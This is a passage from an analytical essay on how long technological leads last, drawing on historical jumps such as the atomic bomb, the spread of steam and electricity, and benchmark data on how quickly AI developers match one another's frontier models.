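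If progress speeds up after a jump, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in performance. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this count quickly and thinks someone should check it. After the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. A laboratory one year ahead would have led by less than half a degree at the old rate and by nearly six degrees at the new one.

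### Macroinventions and microinventions

Historians of the Industrial Revolution usually classify inventions by the novelty of the idea, using terms the economic historian Joel Mokyr introduced in 1990. A macroinvention is a radical new idea without a clear precedent, and a microinvention is a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique. A macroinvention need not cause a jump in performance, since its first version may work badly. *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2020) notes that historians now generally trace the faster productivity growth of the 1820s to macroinventions from the second half of the eighteenth century, which needed decades of small improvements to have that effect.

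Historians disagree about what causes macroinventions. Mokyr attributed them to lucky discoveries that did not respond to economic forces. Robert Allen argued in 2009 that inventors and their backers would not have paid for years of experiments without the prospect of a large return. In Britain, where wages were high, the return came from replacing labour with machines and coal. Allen also thought that macroinventors were typically outsiders to the trade they transformed. The dispute affects how long we should expect a lead to last, because rivals may wait a long time for a breakthrough that takes rare luck, but if high wages make it profitable, everyone who pays those wages has a reason to look for it.

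Nuvolari and colleagues tested these ideas on the 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. They scored each patent by how often it appeared in the technical and legal literature of the time and in modern histories of technology, and by how many biographical dictionaries included the inventor, then treated the highest-scoring patents as macroinventions. The macroinventions did not cluster in time, which fits Mokyr's emphasis on luck, whereas microinventions followed them and tended to rise and fall with the economy. But the macroinventions also tended to save labour, as Allen's theory predicts, and most came from professional engineers rather than outsiders.

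The three authors conclude that the two theories complement each other. But their scores measure fame, which an invention may owe to later improvements. The results also don't show how soon someone else could have made the same breakthrough. Even if nobody could have predicted the date of the first success, a second could have followed a month later.

### How quickly rivals learn and copy

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how fast their technical secrets reached competitors. Rivals generally knew that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months of the decision. Detailed information on how the finished product or process worked generally reached them within about a year.

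Rivals who know how a product works still need time and money to make their own version. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, examined 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. About one imitation in seven cost at least as much as the original. Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

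These averages suggest how long a lead in ordinary industry might last. A product that takes three years to develop would take 2.1 years to copy. A rival that learns the details a year after the launch and then starts work would finish 3.1 years behind. A rival that hears about the project 18 months after it begins, and starts its own at once, would finish about seven months behind. Seven months is an underestimate, because this rival has no finished product to take apart.

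Studies of citations give longer delays. According to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, the most common lag was 4.8 years for technology passing between firms and 3.3 years for science. A citation appears only after someone has used the knowledge and published the result, so these lags include much of the time the follower spent on its own work.

Some followers also catch up faster than others. Mansfield, in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American firms, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm. A leader facing such rivals should expect a shorter lead than the averages imply.

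Governments can keep secrets and spend without regard to profit more easily than firms can. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed when various countries acquired six strategic technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two to acquire each one.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
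| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | Less than 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 5 |

The median gap between the first country and the second is one year. The third country could take much longer. In human spaceflight, for example, China was third and did not follow until 2003. The dates depend on what counts as having the technology. Bostrom puts the United States first in intercontinental missiles, but Grace dates the first one to a successful Soviet test in August 1957.

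The table probably understates the usual lead, because it covers races between two superpowers that spent heavily on the same goals and watched each other closely. It also leaves out technologies in which being first gave a country little power. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* cites electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich without changing the balance of power between countries.

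### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb was the largest of the ten jumps relative to earlier progress, and several countries were working on one at the same time. Ord counts attempts by all five major powers of the Second World War in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

The basic ideas behind the atomic bomb spread quickly. A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of this in 1933 and kept it secret, but Lev Landau had the same idea in the Soviet Union a year later. In January 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could be split. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Germany had a secret project by that spring.

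The countries differed far more in how much they committed. For three years a badly run committee with few resources held back the American programme. British scientists worked out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would blow apart before much of it reacted. They sent their findings to Washington, where the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied, and his visit helped win the project serious support. Over the next three years, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three. At its peak the programme employed one in every thousand Americans. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943.

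The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Soviet spies had penetrated both the American and British programmes, which Ord calls a dramatic success. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked on the American plutonium bomb and passed on its design, which the first Soviet bomb followed closely. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. The American monopoly would then have lasted six or seven years.

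Stolen designs did not give the Soviet Union the material for a bomb. It was short of uranium, and the head of its programme thought that ore and metal captured in Germany had sped up its first plutonium reactor by about a year. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long. Followers can also find cheaper methods. Separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb took about 60% of the American bomb programme's budget, and after the war small teams in both countries built centrifuges that did it about fifty times more efficiently.

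The United States did not turn its four-year nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance. It had very few bombs at first. AI Impacts cites a count of nine built by the end of the 1946 tests, five of which the Americans had already detonated. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the failure of early proposals for international control of nuclear weapons to a lack of American interest and to Stalin's distrust. The monopoly might have mattered more if the United States had had a larger arsenal or a government more willing to threaten its use.

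A developer can therefore make a jump of thousands of years and still lead by only four, even when it tries hard to keep its methods secret. This case can't show how long such leads usually last, because only one of the five countries that tried to build a bomb finished during the war, which leaves a single gap between first and second to measure. That gap also depended a good deal on circumstances. The Soviet Union cut back its nuclear work when Germany invaded in 1941, while American factories were out of reach of enemy bombers. If Briggs had circulated the British report, the first bomb might have come sooner and the monopoly might have lasted longer. Ord warns that future technologies may involve companies rather than countries at war, and that the same process might turn out differently a second time.

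### Large jumps with long leads

Only three of AI Impacts' ten large jumps set records that stood for decades, and few people had much reason to challenge those records. Egyptian builders surpassed the Pyramid of Djoser within about a century, but nobody built anything taller than their tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years. Nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years, but the Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The Paris Gun's altitude record stood until 1942, when another German weapon, the V-2 rocket, exceeded it.

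The telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge are poor evidence of how long a lead lasts. The first cable failed after about a month, and Cyrus Field, who had led the project, needed eight years to lay a lasting replacement, mostly because investors had lost confidence. The bridge lost its record to the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937, but New York and San Francisco were not competing for the same traffic.

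In the remaining four cases, capable rivals had the same goal and soon caught up. Several crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919. An American missile flew its full intercontinental range in November 1958, fifteen months after the Soviet test. By 1988, other materials superconducted at higher temperatures than YBa2Cu3O7. The longest lead among these cases was the four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb.

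The study therefore contains no large jump that gave one party a lead of a decade or more over rivals who were trying hard to match it, even though it was a search for jumps. Such cases are probably uncommon, but four contested jumps are too few to show that they are very rare. If one in four contested jumps produced a lead that long, a random sample of four would still contain no such lead about 32% of the time.

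## How general-purpose technologies spread through economies

A capable rival can match an invention within a few years, but most of the people who could use it adopt it much later. Economists call this wider spread diffusion. Its speed affects whether a sudden advance in one workshop or laboratory causes a sudden rise in national output or a slow one with no clear starting date.

General-purpose technologies take especially long to show their full effect. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 definition, under which most of these technologies are "enabling technologies" that open up opportunities instead of offering finished solutions. An advance in one makes research more productive in the industries that use it, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call innovational complementarity. A better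 microchip, for example, does little for a carmaker until its engineers design something that uses it.

The Industrial Revolution provides some evidence of this effect. In *Why Britain?*, a preliminary draft, Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2022) mapped the links between fields of technology by following inventors who patented in one field and later in another. They looked at 65 macroinventions, the radical new ideas that Mokyr distinguished from small improvements. In the ten years after each one, patenting rose in the fields that drew on the macroinvention's field but not in the fields that supplied ideas to it, which suggests that the macroinventions caused the increase.

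Much of the benefit therefore comes only after other people have done further work. Users must design new products and methods, train workers and reorganise their firms, and some of this can't start until the technology has improved. Meanwhile they spend money on learning, and their old machines and skills lose value. In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that American productivity growth tended to be lower during electrification (1894 to 1930, by their dating) and the information technology era (since 1971) than at other times.

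### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power, and steam did not catch up until 1830, when each supplied 160,000. By 1870 steam supplied more than two million horsepower, but almost half of it was in mining and cotton textiles, and farms had hardly any. These figures come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Nicholas Crafts, 2003), which uses them to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker.

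His method adds two effects. The first comes from giving each worker more steam power, which he calculates by multiplying the growth in horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. The second comes from producing each unit of power more cheaply. He uses the same method for railways.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
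| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

A technology that grows at a steady rate from a tiny base can go unnoticed for decades. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 3.9% a year from 1870 to 1910. But income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income in the earlier period and 2.2% in the later one, so the extra horsepower added about 0.004 percentage points a year to economic growth before 1800 and 0.09 points after 1870.

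Steam supplied little power for so long because it was expensive. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines in the tin mines early in the nineteenth century, but these engines became economical in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830. It then fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

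Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on growth at about 80 years, while the version published in 2004 puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. Neither version measures the benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them, such as larger factories and the trade that better engines and steamships made possible. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, but may have been much larger afterwards. Including them would probably make steam's early contribution look even smaller relative to its later one.

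### Electricity

Electricity took about half as long to spread. Thomas Edison introduced his lamp in 1879 and opened his central generating stations in New York and London in 1881. According to David (1990), electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half.

A factory built for steam or water had one large source of power that turned long overhead shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Many owners added electric motors to this equipment. In group drive, each motor turned a shorter shaft that served several machines. Owners could do without the heavy shafts and belts only with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor.

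With unit drive, factory buildings no longer had to support overhead shafts, so they could be light and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the extra output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy that electric drive saved.

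Most factory owners had good reason to delay switching to electricity, since replacing a working factory was rarely profitable. This changed after about 1914, when large regional power stations made electricity much cheaper, and in the 1920s, when firms were building new plants anyway. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, had grown in manufacturing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

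David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which pushed employers to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. They also warn against using the dynamo to predict how quickly computers will raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology depends on this kind of comparison.

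### Adding up the curves

During the 1920s, total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing, 41% in mining and 14% in farming, but by only 22% in the whole private economy. If the other sectors had surged in different decades from manufacturing, the economy as a whole might have shown no surge.

A numerical example shows how this can happen. The share of potential users who have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the standard formula. If everyone adopts in the end, the percentage of adopters in year *t* is

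100 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *m* is the year in which adoption reaches 50% and *k* sets the speed.

Suppose an economy has five industries of equal size. In each, adoption climbs from 10% to 90% in ten years, which makes *k* about 0.44. The industries reach 50% adoption in years 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.

| Year | Industry A | Industry B | Industry C | Industry D | Industry E | Whole economy |
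|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 15 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 25 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 30 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 70% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 90% |

Each industry's curve rises by 11 percentage points a year at its steepest. The national total rises by about 2 points a year for forty years, and someone who saw only that total could not tell that five separate rapid rises had produced it.

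The smoothness of the total depends on how far apart the industries start relative to how long each takes to adopt the technology, as it did for the five AI developers. If they reached 50% two years apart instead of ten, the total would rise by up to 8 percentage points a year. Smoothness also depends on the industries' sizes. With the original ten-year spacing, if industry C made up 60% of the economy and the others 10% each, the total would rise by nearly 7 points a year around year 30.

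Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve no longer fits when researchers also count how heavily each adopter uses a technology. A country may have had telephones for decades and still be adding lines. The averaging works for curves of other shapes too, but heavier use can keep the total rising long after the last adopter has started.

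### Late arrival and light use

Countries differ even more than industries in when they adopt a technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, and adopted the newer ones faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. These averages cover the whole world, so they don't measure a lead in the sense used here for AI developers. The leader's strongest rival may have followed almost at once.

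Comin and Mestieri's main contribution was to separate how late a technology arrives in a country from how little the country uses it. If researchers plot telephone lines relative to national income over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape but different positions. A curve further to the right means telephones arrived later, and the horizontal distance is the adoption lag. A lower curve means the country uses telephones less, even allowing for when they arrived, which Comin and Mestieri call a lower intensity of use.

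Over two centuries, countries converged in how soon they adopted new technologies but diverged in how intensively they used them. For the spinning machinery of 1779, the average adoption lag was 130 years, according to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018). Lags then fell everywhere, and fell most in the poor countries that had been slowest. But the gap in intensity was wider for recent technologies than for old ones. Across all 25 technologies, non-Western countries' intensity of use was 47% of that in Western countries.

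Suppose one country's use of a technology levels off at 100, and another country starts twenty years later. The gap eventually closes if the second country also reaches 100, but if it levels off at 47, a gap of 53 remains. Shortening the lag from twenty years to five would narrow the gap during the climb but would not change its final size.

Fink and colleagues extended the analysis to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable energy ones. Adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Countries diverged in how intensively they used older technologies but show signs of converging in their use of the newest ones. The newest technologies haven't had long to spread, so this could still change. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, found that countries converged strongly in their use of consumer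 technologies, but more slowly and only partially in their use of production technologies. A country could therefore catch up in telephones well before it caught up in factory equipment.

The same countries also tend to lead in adopting each technology. Comin and colleagues found that countries' rankings by level of adoption were very similar from one technology to the next. The average follower doesn't seem to overtake the leaders when a new technology gives it the chance.

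### One industrial revolution or several

Whether the Industrial Revolution was a local takeoff or a shared one depends on whose lead we measure. No single firm captured the gains. Watt's firm came closest, with a patent on the best steam engine until 1800. But Britain then had less than 2% of the steam power it would have in 1870, and steam was adding about 0.01 percentage points to annual growth. The patent expired decades before steam mattered much to the economy. If steam had transformed production within ten years, his firm would have captured far more of the gains.

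At its peak, steam added only 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, and Crafts concludes that it never dominated British growth. Even in Britain, growth in national output rose gradually. The estimates he uses are 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. Several industries changed abruptly, but over more than a century the national economy made no sudden leap comparable to the one from 10 to 100 in the five-developer example.

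Britain did pull ahead of other countries. Hallmann and colleagues cite estimates that its industrial production grew by 3 to 3.5% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, against 1.7 to 2.5% in France. At the midpoints of those ranges, British production would have grown nearly fivefold in fifty years and French production not quite threefold. They attribute at least a substantial part of the difference to what inventors worked on. British inventors concentrated more than French inventors on fields that helped inventors in many other fields, such as steam engines and machine tools, while the French concentrated more on fields that helped fewer, such as glass and papermaking. Both countries patented a great deal, so Britain did not need to make every breakthrough to gain this advantage.

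Britain's lead over other industrial countries did not last. Steam overtook water power in America in the 1860s, some thirty years after it drew level with water in Britain. Part of that delay was sensible, because steam became the cheaper source in most American locations only in the 1850s. Followers caught up faster with electricity, where Britain trailed America. Parliament set up a national electricity board in 1926, well after the Americans had built large regional networks, yet by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far through British factories as through American ones. David and Wright explain this by the follower's ability to adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

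The lead of the West as a whole lasted much longer. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimated how late countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them. When they put these estimates into a model of growth, technology diffusion accounted for about three quarters of the widening. In the nineteenth century, much of the effect came from non-Western countries adopting technologies later, and in the twentieth it came from their using them less intensively. The "Western" group includes Japan, which industrialised late, so part of the measured gap may come from counting a successful follower among the leaders.

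The Industrial Revolution spread widely among firms, but it was confined to Britain for a few generations and to a group of rich countries for two centuries. People who cite it as proof that AI will have no single winner are usually thinking of firms. Someone in a country that industrialised late could fairly draw the opposite conclusion.

### Which powers rose

If followers can copy a technology, inventing it first may matter less to a country's power than using it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries, whereas the usual account holds that it rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing ones. In his view, this spread takes decades and depends on many people with ordinary engineering skills as well as a few brilliant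 inventors.

Ding's clearest case is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely through its manufacturing, and it became the leading economic power. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it fell short largely because computing spread more slowly through the rest of its economy. His other case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution, where he emphasises that many trades mechanised gradually and that mechanical skills were widely available.

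Three cases can't separate diffusion from everything else that differed between these countries. The United States also had a much larger home market than Germany, with plenty of land and raw materials. David and Wright's comparison of electrification gives Ding some independent support. British and American factories ended up with similar amounts of electric power, but productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, and British growth never came close to that rate between the wars. David and Wright suggest that American high schools supplied workers whom employers could easily train for the new factories, while Britain let apprenticeships decline without replacing them. This fits Ding's emphasis on skills, but it also means that the number of electric motors would have been a poor guide to which country gained more.

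If AI follows the same course, the country that builds AGI first would not necessarily gain the most from it. This argument depends on AI spreading slowly enough for schools and institutions to matter, and a takeoff that finished in a year would give them little time to have an effect.

### World growth as a few modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the history of the world economy since the Stone Age into growth modes, long periods of roughly steady growth with abrupt transitions between them. Hanson estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under modern industry. The shift to farming made growth about 246 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 144 times faster again. If another shift sped up growth by a factor in that range, the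 doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days.

Hanson calls a transition abrupt if it is short compared with the doubling time of the growth mode before it. British growth took roughly a century to speed up from 0.6% to 2.4% a year. Crafts rightly calls this gradual, but it was also abrupt in Hanson's sense, because a century is only about a ninth of the time the farming economy took to double. A transition out of today's economy would be equally abrupt if it took about eight months.

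A single mode can also contain many separate beginnings. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, thousands of years apart, and Hanson's curve combines them all. Even the number of modes is uncertain. Hanson fitted his data well with three modes when he let them interact, but a simple sum of modes needed a fourth between farming and modern industry, which would make the Industrial Revolution two transitions instead of one.

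The main weakness of Hanson's forecast of another jump in growth is the data. Nobody recorded world output for most of this period, so the early figures come from rough population estimates and assumptions about living standards. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to show how growth changed before the modern era. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted world output with one continuous process, without separate growth modes, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The acceleration around the Industrial Revolution is much better documented than anything before it. Without reliable evidence that growth also jumped with the earlier shift to farming, the forecast would rest on a single example.

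## How AI developers have kept pace with one another

Leading AI developers usually match one another within months. The most useful record of their leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each language model's results on many tests into a single score. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.

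### First place on the index

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024, based on data through June 2026. The median model stayed first for about seven weeks.

Companies stayed in first place longer than their models did, because the model that overtook the leader often came from the same company. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led from December 2024 to June 2026 except for two periods of about three weeks each, when Google led. First place passed from one company to another only four times in those eighteen months, though xAI's Grok 4 also tied with OpenAI's o3 for four weeks in the summer of 2025.

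The following table shows how long another developer took to match each record on the index from December 2024 to June 2026, whether or not that developer took first place.

| Record | Score | Released | First match by another developer | Released | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 17 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 Mar 2025 | 14 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.9 | 25 Mar 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 3 weeks |
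| o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 16 Apr 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 Jul 2025 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.5 | 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 | 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.7 | 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 Feb 2026 | 8 weeks |
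| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 Apr 2026 | 10 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.9 | 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 28 May 2026 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.3 | 23 Apr 2026 | None by mid-June 2026 | – | – |

The nine completed leads lasted a median of ten weeks, and the longest lasted fifteen. The three-month gaps in the five-developer example are therefore about right for the leading developers.

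The scores are less precise than they look in the table. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was more than eleven points wide, so it is fairer to call them tied. Scores also change later, because Epoch AI fits them all together and new results for one model can slightly alter the scores of others. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, scored 144.6 in a table from the end of 2025 and 146.6 in one from the middle of 2026.

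The units are also hard to interpret. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Five points near the bottom of the scale may not represent as much extra ability as five near the top. Developers may also report only the tests on which their models do well. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it can't fully correct for a developer that trained its model with the tests in mind.

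### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what people now call reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train these models, which means the models learn by trial and error. Many people saw o1-preview as a breakthrough, and several rivals soon had reasoning models too. This makes reasoning models a good case for asking whether AI had one jump or several.

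On the index, o1-preview scored 135.9, against 130.0 for the best model of June 2024. The top score had risen by only 4.2 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year, so a gain of 5.9 points would have taken 1.8 years at that rate. Subtracting the three months that had passed since June, as AI Impacts does in its study of historical jumps, puts o1-preview about a year and a half ahead of the trend. The full version of o1 followed in December with 142.7 points, about 3.4 years ahead of the same trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more, so neither model would have qualified.

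Even these modest figures are uncertain. The range for o1-preview is 132.4 to 141.8, so its gain before the subtraction could equal between nine months and three and a half years of earlier progress. The old trend also starts with GPT-4, which was so far ahead in 2023 that nobody matched it for a year. A trend that began with weaker models would probably be steeper, which would make the jump smaller.

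The jump was small, but the frontier rose much faster afterwards. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose by 18.6 points, or nearly 14 points a year. That is about four times the earlier rate, even without the gain from o1 itself. Reasoning may not explain all of the faster rise, since developers were also spending more on computing power. In October 2024, six weeks after o1-preview, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 134.3 without being a reasoning model.

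The rivals' reasoning models came out over the next few months:

| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 135.9 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139.7 |
| 21 Jan 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 136.3 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 141.8 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.9 |

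DeepSeek was the first rival to pass o1-preview, a little over four months after OpenAI released it, and Google followed a day later. (Google had published an earlier version of its model in December, but the score is for the January version.) By then OpenAI had released o1, which Google overtook in March. No Chinese developer matched o1 until July 2025, seven months after its release, when Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3.

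Each developer made a leap of roughly the same size. OpenAI's best score rose by about 7 points in five weeks, from GPT-4o to o1-preview. DeepSeek gained about 7 points in less than four weeks, between V3 and R1. Anthropic gained 7.5 points in four months, and Google gained 9 points in seven weeks. This resembles the five-developer example on a small scale, with four companies making the same leap over about six months. Each company's best score rose abruptly, but the frontier kept rising throughout because OpenAI and then Google were already improving on the first version.

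*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The comparison with GPT-4 is still striking, because the same analysis found that an open model took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a recurring cycle in which a leader pulls ahead when a new way of improving models appears, such as larger training runs, reasoning or the ability to carry out long tasks, and the others then copy it. If they are right, averages over several years hide the leads that follow a breakthrough, which are the longest and would matter most in a takeoff.

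### Chinese and open-weight models

Only a handful of American companies typically stay within a few weeks of one another. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Researchers have also measured how far open-weight models lag. A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while the makers of the strongest models generally keep theirs private. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two measurements of lag partly cover the same companies.

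| What researchers compared | Date of the figure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general index | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, AISI cyber tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, AISI cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
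| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show that the gap is steadily closing. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag on its general index at three months in 2025 and four in May 2026, while the lag in the cyber figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shrank. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags close to seven months in its latest results on both cyber tasks and a test that uses photographs of partly built furniture.

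The gap between developers also depends on the type of task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill. On longer exercises, which required a model to carry out many steps by itself in a simulated company network, it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. It also warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen.

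In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the leading American models on cyber tasks.

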